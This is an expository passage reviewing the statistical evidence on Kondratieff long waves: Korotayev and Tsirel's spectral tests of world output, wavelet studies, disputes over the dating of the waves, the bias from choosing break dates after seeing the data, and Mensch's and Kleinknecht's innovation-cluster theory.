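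Diebolt's *Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France* starts from the same worry about trends and uses long-memory models, in which a shock fades over decades instead of lasting for ever as it does in a random walk. The series then drifts in long swings of no fixed length. Diebolt fitted these models to French output, population, school enrolment and education spending from 1820 to 1996. He also fitted a version that allows a persistent cycle of any length, including fifty years. The dominant component had no finite period in any of the series. A second component had a period of 13 years in output and 9 to 22 years in education spending and enrolment, well short of fifty. However, only one of the five series measures output, and 177 years would hold only about three and a half long waves.

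### World output, 1871–2007

Korotayev and Tsirel ran the test that defenders of long waves in output can cite with most confidence. They reasoned that the waves should show up in world output if they belong to the world economy, so they applied spectral analysis to the annual growth rate of world output.

Korotayev and Tsirel reconstructed part of their data. Their source, the historian Angus Maddison, gives world output for only a handful of years before 1950. The countries for which he has annual figures produced about half of world output in 1871 and more than 80% in most years after 1929. Korotayev and Tsirel filled the gaps, above all for China, Russia and India, with the help of economic histories that record crop failures and political upheavals.

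They ran the analysis four times with different treatments of the years from 1914 to 1946, when growth swung far more violently than before or since:

| Treatment of 1914–1946 | Share of variation in the 52-year wave | Significance of the 52-year wave |
|---|---|---|
| No change | about 5% | none: about as high as noise |
| War and first post-war years (1914–19, 1939–46) set to their average growth | at most 8% | none: about as high as noise |
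| All years set to their average growth, 1.5% | about 20%, including a 17-year wave | 6–7% |
| All years set to the average for 1871–2007, 3.2% | about 20%, including a 17-year wave | 6–7% |

All four spectra show a peak at 52 to 53 years, but in the two that keep the interwar years, a cycle of 13 to 15 years is stronger. Korotayev and Tsirel explain the shorter cycle as roughly the interval between the First World War and the Great Depression, and between the Depression and the Second World War. The shorter cycle's peak vanished when they replaced the data for all of 1914–1946. Three disasters about fifteen years apart had produced a peak that could easily have been mistaken for a law of the economy.

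The significance figures come from a formula. Korotayev and Tsirel considered simulating random series on a computer, as in the check described at the end of the last section, and rejected it as laborious and too dependent on each researcher's description of the noise. They assumed instead that the series without any cycle would be a mixture of unrelated noise and noise with a short memory. The spectrum of such a mixture at frequency ω has the form

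*a* + *b*α/(α² + ω²),

which is high at long wavelengths and falls towards a floor at short ones. They estimated *a*, *b* and α from the data and divided the actual spectrum by this curve. A result of 1 means that a wave is exactly as strong as the noise.

At a wavelength chosen in advance, the probability that noise produces a peak at least *x* times its expected height is *e*^−*x*. This is 5% for a peak three times the expected height and 6–7% for one about 2.7 times. Someone who scans the spectrum and picks the tallest peak needs a stricter rule, because one of many peaks is bound to be high. The probability that at least one of *N* wavelengths has a peak that high is 1 − (1 − *e*^−*x*)^*N*. A 137-year record has 68 separable wavelengths, so its tallest peak would have to be 7.2 times the expected height to reach 5%.

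In an appendix, Korotayev and Tsirel generated a random series with no cycle in it and tested the tallest peak in its spectrum. Judged as the tallest peak, it had a significance level of 35%. If someone had predicted that exact wavelength beforehand, the level would have been 0.17%, and the prediction would have seemed strongly confirmed. The more lenient test, for a wavelength predicted beforehand, is fair for the 52-year wave because Kondratieff had proposed a fifty-year cycle long before most of these data existed.

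A significance of 6–7% just misses the usual 5% threshold. Korotayev and Tsirel got below it by treating the 17-year peak as part of the long wave. A regular wave that isn't a perfect sine also contains shorter waves, called harmonics, whose periods are a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its own. Three times 17.2 or 17.3 years is close to 52, so they took the 17-year wave as the third harmonic of the long one. Together the two waves have a significance of 4–5%, from which they concluded that the data support Kondratieff waves in world output.

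Reading the 17-year wave as the third harmonic of a fifty-year wave is doubtful. Near 17 years, a 137-year record can separate only periods of 15.2, 17.1 and 19.6 years, so the third harmonic of any wave between about 46 and 59 years would fall in or beside the same peak. This makes the match to within 1% much less remarkable than it sounds. Korotayev and Tsirel also chose the 17-year wave after seeing it in the spectrum, and they warn that its timing shifts with small changes in the data.

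The treatment of the war years matters more. The two treatments that change the data least show no long wave, and the wave appears only when a constant replaces the values for 33 of the 137 years. There is a reasonable case for this, since world wars may be outside shocks that hide the economy's own rhythm. But Kondratieff held that wars are part of the waves, and the replaced years include the Great Depression, which long-wave authors usually count as the classic downswing. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* repeats the complaint of two historians of technology, Chris Freeman and Francisco Louçã, that such corrections amount to studying history by erasing part of it.

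The 104 years that remain after the replacement have room for only two 52-year waves, with a gap in the middle. If the wave were regular, each of its four half-waves would contribute about a quarter of its strength. The average growth rates that Korotayev and Tsirel give for each phase allow a rough check. Growth averaged 4.84% a year in 1947–1973 and between 1.7% and 3.5% in the other remaining phases. With 1914–1946 set to the overall average, the 1947–1973 boom alone supplies more than half of the wave's strength, with or without a straight-line trend removed first.

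Data from before 1870 offered a partial out-of-sample test, which the theory failed for the world as a whole. World output should have grown faster in the upswing of 1851–1875 than in the downswing of 1876–1894, but it grew by 1.26% a year in the upswing and 1.68% in the downswing. Korotayev and Tsirel blame the Taiping Rebellion and the famines and epidemics around it, which devastated China when its economy was about four times the size of Britain's. Output in sixteen Western economies did grow faster in the upswing, by 2.45% a year against 2.16%. They infer that the world economy was not yet integrated enough to move with the West. That may well be true, but they reached this explanation after the test had failed, and it removes another large event from the record.

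Even with the wave accepted, the spectrum gave no clear forecast: Korotayev and Tsirel drew two opposite readings of the 2008 crisis from it.

### Wavelets

A sine wave has the same height throughout the record, so a war in 1914 affects the estimate for every year. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation that dies away on both sides. The researcher slides it along the series and stretches it to different lengths, which allows the estimated waves to change in height and length over time. Wavelets also work on series with a trend, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a trend curve or cut out the wars.

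Marco Gallegati's *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* analyzes wholesale prices in France, Britain and the United States from 1791 to 2012 and world output growth from 1871 to 2012. The wavelet method separates movements in the data by period, into bands of 2–4, 4–8, 8–16, 16–32 and 32–64 years. Gallegati took the last band as the Kondratieff wave. In prices, this band shows five waves, and their turning points up to the 1930s mostly agree with the traditional ones. In world output, its phases closely resemble Korotayev and Tsirel's, except in the 1920s.

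This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a filter that passes only periods between 32 and 64 years will return waves of about that length from any series that wanders, including a random walk. Evidence for a cycle therefore has to come from the strength of that band relative to the others. After Gallegati set aside the slowest movements, the 32–64 band was the strongest in Britain and the United States, though in France the 16–32 band was slightly stronger. But as he notes, most economic series vary more at longer wavelengths. In a random walk, the variation roughly doubles from each band to the next longer one, so the longest remaining band will normally be the strongest even without a cycle.

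Gallegati's results also undercut the idea that prices and output share one wave. Output troughs came in 1885, 1944 and 1987, and price troughs in 1896, 1935 and 1972. Output reached its first trough 11 years before prices did and its last trough 15 years after.

Focacci applied wavelets to twelve of Kondratieff's original series and to output per head in ten countries, with some data going back to the thirteenth century. The five series of commodity and government bond prices fluctuated most strongly in the 32–64 year band. The other seven, which cover wages, trade, coal, iron and lead, did not, and neither did output per head in any country. Focacci concluded that the long wave holds for Kondratieff's price series but not for the other data.

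This is the same split between prices and output that van Ewijk found, but the method could have produced it on its own. Focacci did not remove trends, and in all seven failing series the strongest movement had a period of more than 128 years, which is longer than any of those series. The coal output series, for example, covers 63 years. The wavelet was picking up growth, which hides any slower or faster wave. Prices and bonds had little trend, so they did not have this problem. The positive results are also open to doubt, because Focacci tested the series against white noise, a test that any wandering series passes easily, and the French price series covers only 65 years, a little more than one long wave.

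### Kufenko's double test

Kufenko's test compares two ways of removing a trend that distort a spectrum in opposite directions. Smoothing filters favour long wavelengths, while differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the year before, favours short ones. It shrinks a 52-year wave to 12% of its height and enlarges a four-year wave by 41%. A cycle is probably real if it appears after both treatments and probably an artifact if it appears after only one.

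For each country, Kufenko adjusted outliers, then prepared a filtered and a differenced version of the series. He compared each spectrum with that of noise with the same year-to-year correlation, and counted a cycle only if it stood out at the 90% level or better in both versions. Cycles of three to five and seven to eleven years passed this test, but cycles of 15 to 25 years did not, which agrees with Howrey's finding that Kuznets's data processing had created his long swings.

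The test provides no direct evidence about fifty-year waves, because Kufenko set the filter to remove all periods above 25 years. It does bear on Korotayev and Tsirel, whose result depends on a 17-year wave for significance at the 5% level. That wave lies in the range that failed Kufenko's test, although Kufenko tested individual countries rather than the world as a whole, as Korotayev and Tsirel did.

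His point about differencing partly helps the defenders of long waves. A growth rate is a yearly difference, so a long wave in the level of output becomes a faint one in growth. Korotayev and Tsirel's wave raises and lowers world growth by only half a percentage point, but that would carry output about 4% above and below its trend, which is a large movement. Differencing therefore explains why the wave accounts for so little of the variation in growth. It does not explain why the wave is not statistically significant, because differencing weakens the noise at that wavelength just as much.

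### If the waves need not be regular

Defenders of long waves answer the negative spectral results by arguing that a periodogram tests for sine waves of fixed length, whereas Kondratieff's theory doesn't require a fixed length. Diebolt accepts this reply, although his own search for a long cycle failed. He argues that spectral analysis assumes a regularity that nobody has verified and that a cycle doesn't need, so it can neither prove nor refute long waves. Gallegati prefers wavelets for the same reason.

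A cycle can vary in length, as heartbeats do. If one wave lasts 45 years and the next lasts 60, the cycle's strength would be spread over several wavelengths, and a short record would show no clear peak. A negative spectral test is therefore good evidence against a regular fifty-year wave but weak evidence against an irregular one.

But a forecaster who accepts this defence can no longer use the cycle to date the next turning point. Gallegati's American price wave has troughs in 1847, 1895, 1937, 1969 and 2000, at intervals of 48, 42, 32 and 31 years. Someone in 1937 who had correctly identified the first three troughs and added the average interval to the last would have expected the next one in 1982, but it came in 1969. Even that forecast relies on information unavailable in 1937, because the method dates the 1937 trough partly from prices in later decades.

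Giving up regularity also makes the theory harder to test. If a long wave may last anywhere from 30 to 60 years, almost any sequence of good and bad decades will fit the theory, and a missed date no longer counts against it. To forecast a turning point, a defender needs a cause that is observable before growth changes and that has preceded earlier turning points by a reasonably steady interval.

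## Disputes over the dates of the waves

Finding a cause that precedes each turning point requires knowing when the turning points were. Long-wave researchers have published dozens of chronologies, which agree closely about the late nineteenth century and much less about the twentieth.

### The chronologies side by side

In *The Long Wave Debate 3*, a chapter of his book *Long Cycles* (1988), the political scientist Joshua Goldstein collected the dates that 33 scholars gave for the waves. The table lists seven of these schemes and the data behind them.

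| Author and data | Trough | Peak | Trough | Peak | Trough | Peak | Trough | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kondratieff, prices and output | 1787–93 | 1810–17 | 1844–51 | 1870–75 | 1890–96 | 1914–20 | | |
| Schumpeter and Kuznets, general activity | 1787 | 1814 | 1843 | 1870 | 1898 | 1925 | | |
| Burns and Mitchell, British prices | 1789 | 1813 | 1849 | 1873 | 1896 | 1920 | 1933 | |
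| Dupriez, wholesale prices | 1789–92 | 1808–14 | 1846–51 | 1872–73 | 1895–96 | 1920 | 1939–46 | 1974 |
| Rostow, mainly prices | 1790 | 1815 | 1848 | 1873 | 1896 | 1920 | 1935 | 1951 |
| Mandel, British industrial output | | 1827 | 1848 | 1876 | 1894 | 1914 | 1939 | 1968 |
| Van Duijn, world industrial output | | | 1845 | 1872 | 1892 | 1929 | 1948 | 1973 |

All seven schemes have a peak between 1870 and 1876 and a trough between 1890 and 1898. American prices peaked earlier, in 1864, near the end of the Civil War.

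The dating schemes disagree about when the wave that was rising before the First World War peaked. Schemes based on prices put the peak in 1920, when prices stopped rising. Schemes based on output put it either in 1913 or 1914, just before the war, or in 1929, at the end of the boom that followed. The choice depends on how researchers interpret that boom. Bieshaar and Kleinknecht treat it as post-war reconstruction, because the 1929 peak is much stronger in countries that fought than in neutral Sweden. Van Duijn, a Dutch economist, counts it as part of the upswing.

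The schemes contradict each other on the period after the Second World War. The American economic historian Walt Rostow, who followed prices, puts a peak in 1951 and a trough in 1972, so most of the post-war boom falls in his downswing. Van Duijn puts a peak in 1973. Goldstein first put the peak in 1968 and later in the same book moved it to 1980. A forecaster who adds fifty years to the last peak gets 2001 from Rostow, 2018 from the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, 2023 from van Duijn and 2030 from Goldstein's revised date.

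Fayolle (1994), in *Le repérage macroéconomique des fluctuations longues*, points out that authors' dates for the same turning point often differ by about the length of a major business cycle, and asks whether long waves have turning zones rather than turning points. Kondratieff had already given each turning point a range of five to seven years.

### How independent the dates are

Goldstein makes the best case for a consensus on the dates. He built a base scheme from four authors: the historian Fernand Braudel for 1495 to 1650, Andre Gunder Frank for 1650 to 1790, Kondratieff up to 1917 and Mandel after that. He then compared the other schemes with it, and in nearly all of them the peaks and troughs paired one to one with his. He called this a "remarkable consensus", since the schemes came from Marxists, followers of Schumpeter and economists with little in common with either.

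However, several of the 33 schemes depend on one another. Four of them supplied the base scheme, so they were bound to fit it. Kuznets worked out his dates from Schumpeter's, with Schumpeter's advice and consent. Braudel relied heavily on the French economist Gaston Imbert, whose dates Goldstein counts as a separate scheme.

Authors who worked separately often used the same kind of data. Imbert dated English prices, as did Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Their dates from 1849 onwards are identical: 1849, 1873, 1896, 1920 and 1933. The match confirms that they read the price record correctly, but it does not count as two independent pieces of evidence for a wave.

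Some authors did reach similar dates without copying. Van Gelderen dated the waves before Kondratieff did, and Trotsky later arrived at a similar chronology. Hecht quotes the economist Francisco Louçã, who thinks Trotsky probably didn't know van Gelderen's work and takes the coincidence as a sign that the waves were a real feature of nineteenth-century capitalism. The agreement between van Gelderen and Trotsky is good evidence that the swings were real. But they were describing the same few decades of the same economies, so we can't infer from their agreement whether the pattern will recur.

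Goldstein also accepted loose matches. Van Duijn's peak of 1929 is 12 years from the base scheme's 1917. In a regular fifty-year cycle, a year picked at random lies on average 12.5 years from the nearest peak, so this match is about as good as chance. Goldstein set aside Rainer Metz's dates for Cologne wheat prices as a "stray" scheme because they hardly fit. The schemes agree much more closely than chance would produce on 1873 and 1896, but not on later dates.

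### Average growth between the dates

The obvious test of a wave in output is to fix the dates of its phases, calculate average growth in each, and see whether fast and slow phases alternate. Goldstein found six scholars who had done this and reported alternation, all of whom explained long waves by crises of capitalism. But several had chosen the turning points separately for each series, from its own peaks and troughs, and Goldstein notes that this makes it easy to get alternating growth rates.

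Whether American industry shows an upswing can depend on how the phases are dated and which data are used. Mandel dated the phases from output and reported that growth rose from 4.9% a year in 1874–1893 to 5.9% in 1894–1913, as the theory predicts. The Dutch economist van der Zwan dated them from price movements and used an index of manufacturing. He found no upswing, with growth of 5.4% a year in 1874–1894 and 5.3% in 1896–1913.

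Taking the dates from prices can also hide a real wave in output. Fayolle explains that if output lagged prices by about a dozen years, a quarter of a long wave, the wave could vanish from the averages. Output would be the same distance from its trend at the start and end of every price phase, so growth would look the same in all of them. But a researcher who allows each series its own lag is again choosing the dates from the data.

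### Eleven series and one chronology

Bieshaar and Kleinknecht tried to avoid this problem by testing a single chronology on many countries. They rejected spectral analysis as too sensitive to short records and to the choice of trend. They used eleven series of industrial production or national product, two each for Britain, France and the world, and one each for Germany, Belgium, the United States, Italy and Sweden. The longest began in 1780, and most ran to about 1980.

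They used Mandel's turning years, roughly 1847, 1873, 1893, 1913 and 1939, because these were closest to Kondratieff's and because Mandel meant them to apply to the whole world market. Within each phase they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of output,

ln *y* = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*t*,

where *b*ᵢ is the growth rate in phase *i*. They also required neighbouring lines to meet at the turning year *T*ᵢ:

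*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*T*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ₊₁ + *b*ᵢ₊₁*T*ᵢ.

The fitted lines form a continuous zigzag, so output cannot jump from one level to another at a turning point. The growth rate in each phase depends on every year's figure, not just the first and last. The drawback is a "harmonica effect", in which moving one turning year changes the slopes of all the lines, with smaller changes farther away.

Bieshaar and Kleinknecht then corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's deviation from the line to resemble the previous year's. Business cycles cause this, and ignoring it leads to a wrong estimate of how much information the data contain. They fitted the lines, estimated how each deviation depended on the two before it, refitted the lines to account for that pattern, and repeated this until the estimates settled. Using one, three or four earlier years instead of two made little difference.

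Finally, they used a one-sided t-test to check whether growth changed in the predicted direction at each turning point. A confidence level of 99.9% is strong evidence for the long wave, one near 50% means no difference in growth, and one near zero means growth clearly changed in the opposite direction.

From about 1890, growth in France, Germany, the United States and both world series rose and fell as predicted, with confidence levels from fairly good to excellent. Before 1893, growth in these series did not differ significantly between upswings and downswings, and in several cases it was slower in the supposed upswing. Italy and Sweden fitted the predicted pattern from 1861, when their data begin, although the evidence for their first phase was weak. Belgium fitted it strongly from the 1830s, but Britain did so only from the interwar period. British growth mainly followed one very long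 swing, speeding up until the 1870s and slowing afterwards.

The table gives average annual growth for three of the series, using dates that Bieshaar and Kleinknecht adjusted to each one.

| Phase | Belgian industry | Swedish national output | World industry, without mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upswing | | | 1792–1825: 2.6% |
| Downswing | 1831–1847: 1.8% | | 1825–1847: 3.9% |
| Upswing | 1847–1873: 3.9% | 1861–1874: 3.1% | 1847–1871: 3.8% |
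| Downswing | 1873–1889: 1.2% | 1874–1891: 2.0% | 1871–1883: 3.0% |
| Upswing | 1889–1913: 3.2% | 1891–1912: 3.4% | 1883–1910: 3.8% |
| Downswing | 1913–1946: 0.2% | 1912–1935: 2.2% | 1910–1950: 2.5% |
| Upswing | 1946–1975: 3.9% | 1935–1971: 4.5% | 1950–1974: 5.5% |
| Downswing | 1975–1982: 1.1% | 1971–1980: 1.4% | 1974–1980: 2.4% |

Bieshaar and Kleinknecht offered three explanations for the missing early waves. The early statistics may be poor, especially for new industries, which statisticians often notice only once they have grown. Stronger movements, such as Britain's industrial rise and decline, may have hidden the wave. Or the wave may occur only in mature capitalism, which would fit Belgium, an early industrialiser. But Britain industrialised before Belgium and has the weakest pattern, so the third explanation can't account for Britain without the second.

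### Dates chosen with the data in view

Bieshaar and Kleinknecht admitted that their test could not find the turning years, and that this was a weakness. They took the years from the literature, but Mandel had worked them out from industrial output and trade in some of the same countries, so the hypothesis was based partly on the data used to test it.

They also changed the dates after looking at the results. Mandel had ended the post-war upswing in 1966 or 1967, but neither year fitted in a first test. They used 1974 instead, arguing that Mandel had drawn up his chronology in the early 1970s and that they had another decade of data. They tried both of Mandel's dates for the trough before that upswing, 1939 and 1948, and based their main results on 1939. In the American series, 1948 would have put the wartime boom in the downswing and cut one confidence level from 99% to 90%. They rejected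 1929 and 1951, which other authors had used, arguing that these years would bias the test against the long wave.

For their "soft" chronology, used in the table above, they removed a trend from each series, smoothed the deviations with a nine-year average, and moved Mandel's dates to the nearest turning points on the graph. This improved most confidence levels only slightly. The largest gain was in Sweden, where one level rose from 85.5% to 96.1%. The results are therefore not very sensitive to small changes in the dates, which counts in the test's favour. But the soft dates also cast some doubt on Mandel's idea of a single world wave, because the late nineteenth-century downswing ends in 1882 in Germany and 1898 in Italy, and the post-war upswing starts in 1935 in Sweden and 1950 in world industry.

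### Why the significance levels are too good

A turning year picked after seeing the data needs a stricter test than one fixed beforehand, as does the tallest peak in a spectrum. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an economy grows fast or slowly in each decade, with no cycle or lasting change. Six decades give 64 equally likely sequences. One economist decides in advance to look for a slowdown after the third decade, and accepts only three fast decades followed by three slow ones, which has a 1 in 64 chance, or 1.6%. Another economist looks at the record first and tests whichever decade seems to be the turning point. This economist would also accept one, two, four or five fast decades followed by slow ones, so five sequences qualify and the chance is 7.8%. If the second economist reports a level of 1.6%, the true chance of a false positive is five times the reported one.

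Flexible dates make it easier to fit a wave by chance, and the problem gets worse with more turning points. Twelve decades, each classed as an upswing or a downswing, can form 4,096 sequences. If the wave must begin with an upswing and every phase must last exactly three decades, one sequence fits. If a phase may last two, three or four decades, 36 fit.

In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) measured the effect of choosing a break date from the data, using the dispute over whether the trend of American output broke in 1973. He generated 1,000 artificial series from each of two models of American output, neither of which contained a break. In each series he picked the date where a break looked most likely and applied the usual 5% test. He found a "significant" break in at least 98% of the series when he searched the whole period from 1948 to 1987, and in 50% to 63% when he searched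 only 1973 to 1978.

Part of the error came from the standard statistical tables, which are too lenient for data like these even when the date is fixed in advance. After Christiano corrected for that, the six-year search still produced false breaks in 17% to 20% of the series. In the actual data, the ordinary test gave the 1973 break a significance level of 4.5%, which would normally count as evidence. Allowing for the choice of date within 1973–1978 raised the level to between 40% and 60%, so the same search would find a break at least that strong in roughly half of all series that had none.

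Christiano adds that a researcher who examines only a few dates may have got them from someone who had examined all the data. Anyone who takes turning years from the long-wave literature has this problem, as does a forecaster who spots a change of pace on a chart of AI progress and then tests it on the same chart. The strictest correction, however, will often miss real breaks.

Some of Bieshaar and Kleinknecht's results would probably survive a harsh correction. The slowdown around the First World War and the faster growth that followed it each have a confidence level of 99.8% or more in Belgium, Germany, Italy, Sweden, the United States and one of the world series. Weaker results, such as the 95.9% for Germany's slowdown in 1974, probably would not survive. But the strong results mainly confirm that output grew slowly between the wars and quickly afterwards, which was not in dispute. Bieshaar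 and Kleinknecht said they had not shown a true cycle, because there were too few phases for statistics alone to show one. They thought the idea would become credible only if someone could explain why each upswing must turn into a downswing and each downswing into an upswing.

Sceptics can also choose dates poorly. Solomou tested for breaks in growth rates by comparing groups of business cycles, and Fayolle objects to how he grouped them. French commodity output grew quickly until 1869, slowly on average until 1892 and quickly again until 1912, which fits a long wave. Solomou tested for breaks in 1875, 1882, 1892 and 1899, but did not present a test of 1869 and 1892 together.

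Goldstein, in *Defining Long Cycles*, responds by giving up most significance testing. He argues that world history has happened only once, so it is not a sample from anything, and that statistics should describe it and help choose between rival theories. He defines a long wave as a sequence of alternating phases, whatever their length in years. In his base scheme the phases last from 10 to 39 years, which is too wide a range for dating the next one. He thinks that when many economic series rise and fall together across the world, there must be a deeper process behind them, but a world war would also make them move together.

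### Kondratieff's dates re-estimated

Kondratieff's published dates do not always match the results of his own method. Hecht repeated Kondratieff's regressions for English prices and smoothed the deviations, and two of the resulting turning points were far from the published ones. The table also includes the dates from Hecht's unobserved components model.

| English wholesale prices | Trough | Peak | Trough | Peak | Trough | Peak |
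|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kondratieff's published dates | 1789 | 1814 | 1849 | 1873 | 1896 | 1920 |
| Kondratieff's method, repeated | 1788 | 1803 | 1830 | 1873 | 1895 | 1920 |
| Unobserved components model | 1780 | 1809 | 1839 | 1868 | 1898 | 1925 |

The date of the peak shifts by 11 years and that of the following trough by 19. Hecht concludes that Kondratieff ignored the smoothed curve here and took the dates from the chart of raw prices. All three methods agree fairly well on the later turning points, as does the rest of the literature. The model's dates of 1780 and 1925 are the first and last years of the data, so they may only reflect where the data begin and end.

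The model's estimates of the wave's length range from 39 years for English iron output to 61 for French prices. The French series covers only 68 years, barely more than one such wave. For English coal output, the model gives a cycle of 54 years, but its intervals from peak to peak and trough to trough average only 40 years.

Hecht still concludes in favour of a fifty-year wave, based largely on averages. Across all the series, the average wave length is 47.9 years using Kondratieff's published dates, 45.2 when his method is repeated, and 46.6 or 49.3 using the model, depending on how the cycle is measured. These figures are close, but averaging cancels errors only if the errors are independent. Hecht's series all cover the same two and a half waves, and three of the series are wholesale price indices that moved largely together.

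Hecht's evidence that the waves sustain themselves is the damping factor, the share of a cycle's height that remains after one year if nothing disturbs it. A factor of 1 means the cycle never fades, and Hecht's estimates are all above 0.98. But small annual losses add up over a long wave. The factor for French prices is 0.985, which leaves only about 39% of the wave's height after 61 years. English iron keeps about 54% after one cycle. In eleven of the sixteen series the factor is practically 1, but a model fitted to two swings of similar size would tend to produce a factor near 1 whether the economy or a pair of wars had caused the swings.

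The different lengths also lead to different forecasts. Counting forward from the last peak the model finds in each series puts the next peak in 1952 for English iron and 1979 for French prices.

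## Innovation clusters as a cause of long waves

There are too few long waves for statistics alone to prove a cycle, and dating them better cannot show whether another will follow, so defenders needed a cause. Kleinknecht (1987) tested one candidate, waves of innovation, in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*

A mechanism can help distinguish a cycle from a run of unrelated episodes because it can be tested on data other than growth figures. If long slumps drive firms to new technology that later revives growth, the pattern should appear in patents, product launches and research budgets. Historians have far more data on those than on waves, so a tested mechanism could support a forecast from a short record. Anyone who expects AI progress to accelerate needs a tested mechanism too, because the AI record is also short.

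### From Schumpeter to Mensch

Schumpeter explained long waves by innovation. According to Kleinknecht's *Innovationsschübe und Lange Wellen*, he linked the upswing of 1787 to steam power, coal, iron and textiles, that of 1843 to railways, steamships and steel, and that of 1898 to electricity, chemicals and the petrol and diesel engines. The first firm to sell a radically new product earns a temporary monopoly profit. Imitators follow, and the new industry expands until the market fills up and competition erodes profits.

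Kuznets objected in his 1940 review that Schumpeter had neither shown that radical innovations come in bunches nor explained why they should. Schumpeter attributed this to exceptional entrepreneurs appearing in bunches, which leaves the bunching of entrepreneurs unexplained. Silverberg points out that Schumpeter's theory didn't need unrelated innovations to cluster. One radical innovation sets off a swarm of imitations and improvements, and a big enough innovation could start a wave alone.

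In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch argued the stronger claim that basic innovations, which create new industries, cluster in the depths of long depressions, as in the 1880s and the 1930s. He distinguished these from improvements to existing products. *Phases of Economic Growth, 1850–1973* notes that Mensch described growth as a series of S-shaped spurts separated by short turbulent intervals, rather than as a strict long wave.

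In this "depression trigger" account, firms keep improving existing products while they sell well, because that is safer and more profitable than replacing them. Firms that have invested in the old technology also fight the new one. Engineers went on improving the water wheel for at least a century after Watt's steam engine, and the gas industry introduced a much brighter lamp after electric lighting had begun to threaten it. Eventually improvements bring less and less, markets fill up and factories stand idle. Firms then have to choose between a price war in the old industries and a gamble on new ones. Enough of them gamble to start new industries, which drive the next upswing until they too mature. In *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935*, Mensch argued that the slump itself came about because firms had, for too many years, introduced too many innovations that cut costs and too few that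 expanded markets.

If this is right, each phase brings on the next, as Kondratieff claimed. The weak step is the idea that firms gamble during a depression, when sales are hardest to predict. The economists John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete argued in 1981 that firms were more likely to take such risks in a boom, when markets are growing and profits are high. Kleinknecht accepted that the pressure to switch is strongest when the risks are greatest, and called this a contradiction of capitalism.

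### How compilers make a list of basic innovations

To test the claim, researchers need a dated list of basic innovations. Mensch took his from *The Sources of Invention*, a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman. Silverberg notes that the book was not meant as a representative sample and dealt more with inventions than with innovations. An invention is dated by its idea or patent, while an innovation is dated by its first production or sale, which may come decades later.

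Haustein and Neuwirth compiled 182 cases, including the 90 that Mensch had used. They dated each innovation to its first production or market launch, then scored it on two seven-level scales, one for how widely people could apply it and one for its technical level. They admitted that innovations were often hard to place on the scales. Compilers also date innovations differently. For example, one lists the first commercially successful steamship, and another lists the first steamship to cross the Atlantic.

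Kleinknecht set six lists side by side. The table adds up his five-year counts by decade.

| List | 1910s | 1920s | 1930s | 1940s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Duijn | 8 | 3 | 14 | 11 |
| Haustein and Neuwirth | 8 | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| Mensch | 2 | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| Mensch, corrected by Clark, Freeman and Soete | 4 | 7 | 18 | 16 |
| Kleinknecht | 0 | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| Kleinknecht, regrouped by Freeman and co-authors | 0 | 6 | 16 | 13 |

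The 1930s have the most innovations in every list, including those that Mensch's critics revised, so Mensch did not simply invent the cluster. But his own list has two and a half times as many innovations in the 1930s as in the 1940s, which suggests that the depression triggered the cluster. After his critics' corrections, the two decades are nearly equal, and the cluster continues into the war and the start of the boom. Kleinknecht accepted this correction and replaced Mensch's narrow clusters with broad waves.

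All the lists also share a bias that corrections cannot remove, because compilers judge an innovation basic partly by whether a large industry later grew out of it. An invention of the 1930s had a better chance of founding a large industry because a long boom followed, so the boom may be the reason the innovation is on the list, rather than a result of the innovation. The lists of milestones that some writers have used to date a singularity have a similar problem.

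### Kleinknecht's tests and their critics

For his main test, Kleinknecht merged the lists of Mensch, van Duijn, and Haustein and Neuwirth into one of 311 cases. He took the dates of the economic phases from his work with Bieshaar and moved them back 12 years, assuming that innovation leads growth. This gave two periods in which innovations should have been frequent, 1881–1901 and 1927–1962, with lulls before, between and after them. He used a t-test to compare the average number per year in neighbouring periods. Every change from 1861 to 1968 was significant and in the predicted direction. In the Haustein and Neuwirth list alone, the yearly average rose from 0.86 to 1.76, fell to 0.81 and rose again to 1.44. Each of those changes was significant at about 2%, but the drop to 1.27 after 1962 was not.

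Kleinknecht repeated the test on about a thousand "breakthrough" patents that the British patent specialist R. Baker had selected for 363 items, such as the zip fastener. Product patents showed the same swings from 1881 to 1962, though somewhat less clearly. This is better evidence than the merged list because Baker worked independently of the other compilers. However, patents for production processes did not follow the pattern, and Kleinknecht left them out of the test.

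In the merged list, Kleinknecht counted an innovation three times if it appeared in all three source lists, reasoning that agreement between compilers made it a safer case. But Haustein and Neuwirth had started from Mensch's cases, and van Duijn also knew them, so some of their agreement came from copying.

The choice of dates is a more serious problem. Solomou had tested some of the same lists in 1986 and found them consistent with random shocks. Kleinknecht replied that Solomou had applied Mensch's narrow cluster dates to van Duijn's list, in which the cluster is broad. Both tested dates chosen by people who already knew the history. The theory also doesn't explain why the lead should be 12 years, although Kleinknecht found that 10 or 15 gave similar results. Silverberg objects that dividing a series into periods in this way may pick out stretches that had many or few innovations by chance.

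Kleinknecht's averages for the Haustein and Neuwirth list imply 18 innovations in 1861–1881 and 37 in 1881–1901. If the dates had been fixed in advance, an increase that large would have a probability below 1% under a constant underlying rate, which would be strong evidence that the rate rose. But the dates came from the same history as the innovations, so the probability is unknown.

Freeman and his co-authors also argued that if depressions stimulate radical innovation, firms should respond by spending more on research and applying for more patents. But American industry cut its research spending by more than 10% between 1931 and 1934, and American patents broadly rose and fell with the economy from 1840 to 1980. Kleinknecht answered that these totals mostly measure improvements to existing products, which should decline in a slump according to his theory. He pointed out that the number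 of industrial research laboratories founded each year rose quickly between 1929 and 1936.

The laboratory figures support his theory. But he also counted as support a list of 195 radical British innovations, assembled by his critics, that peaks in the late 1930s and again in the late 1950s. He suggested that the second peak arose because British firms lagged behind the world's first users. A theory that fits peaks in both the depression and the boom predicts little about when innovations occur.

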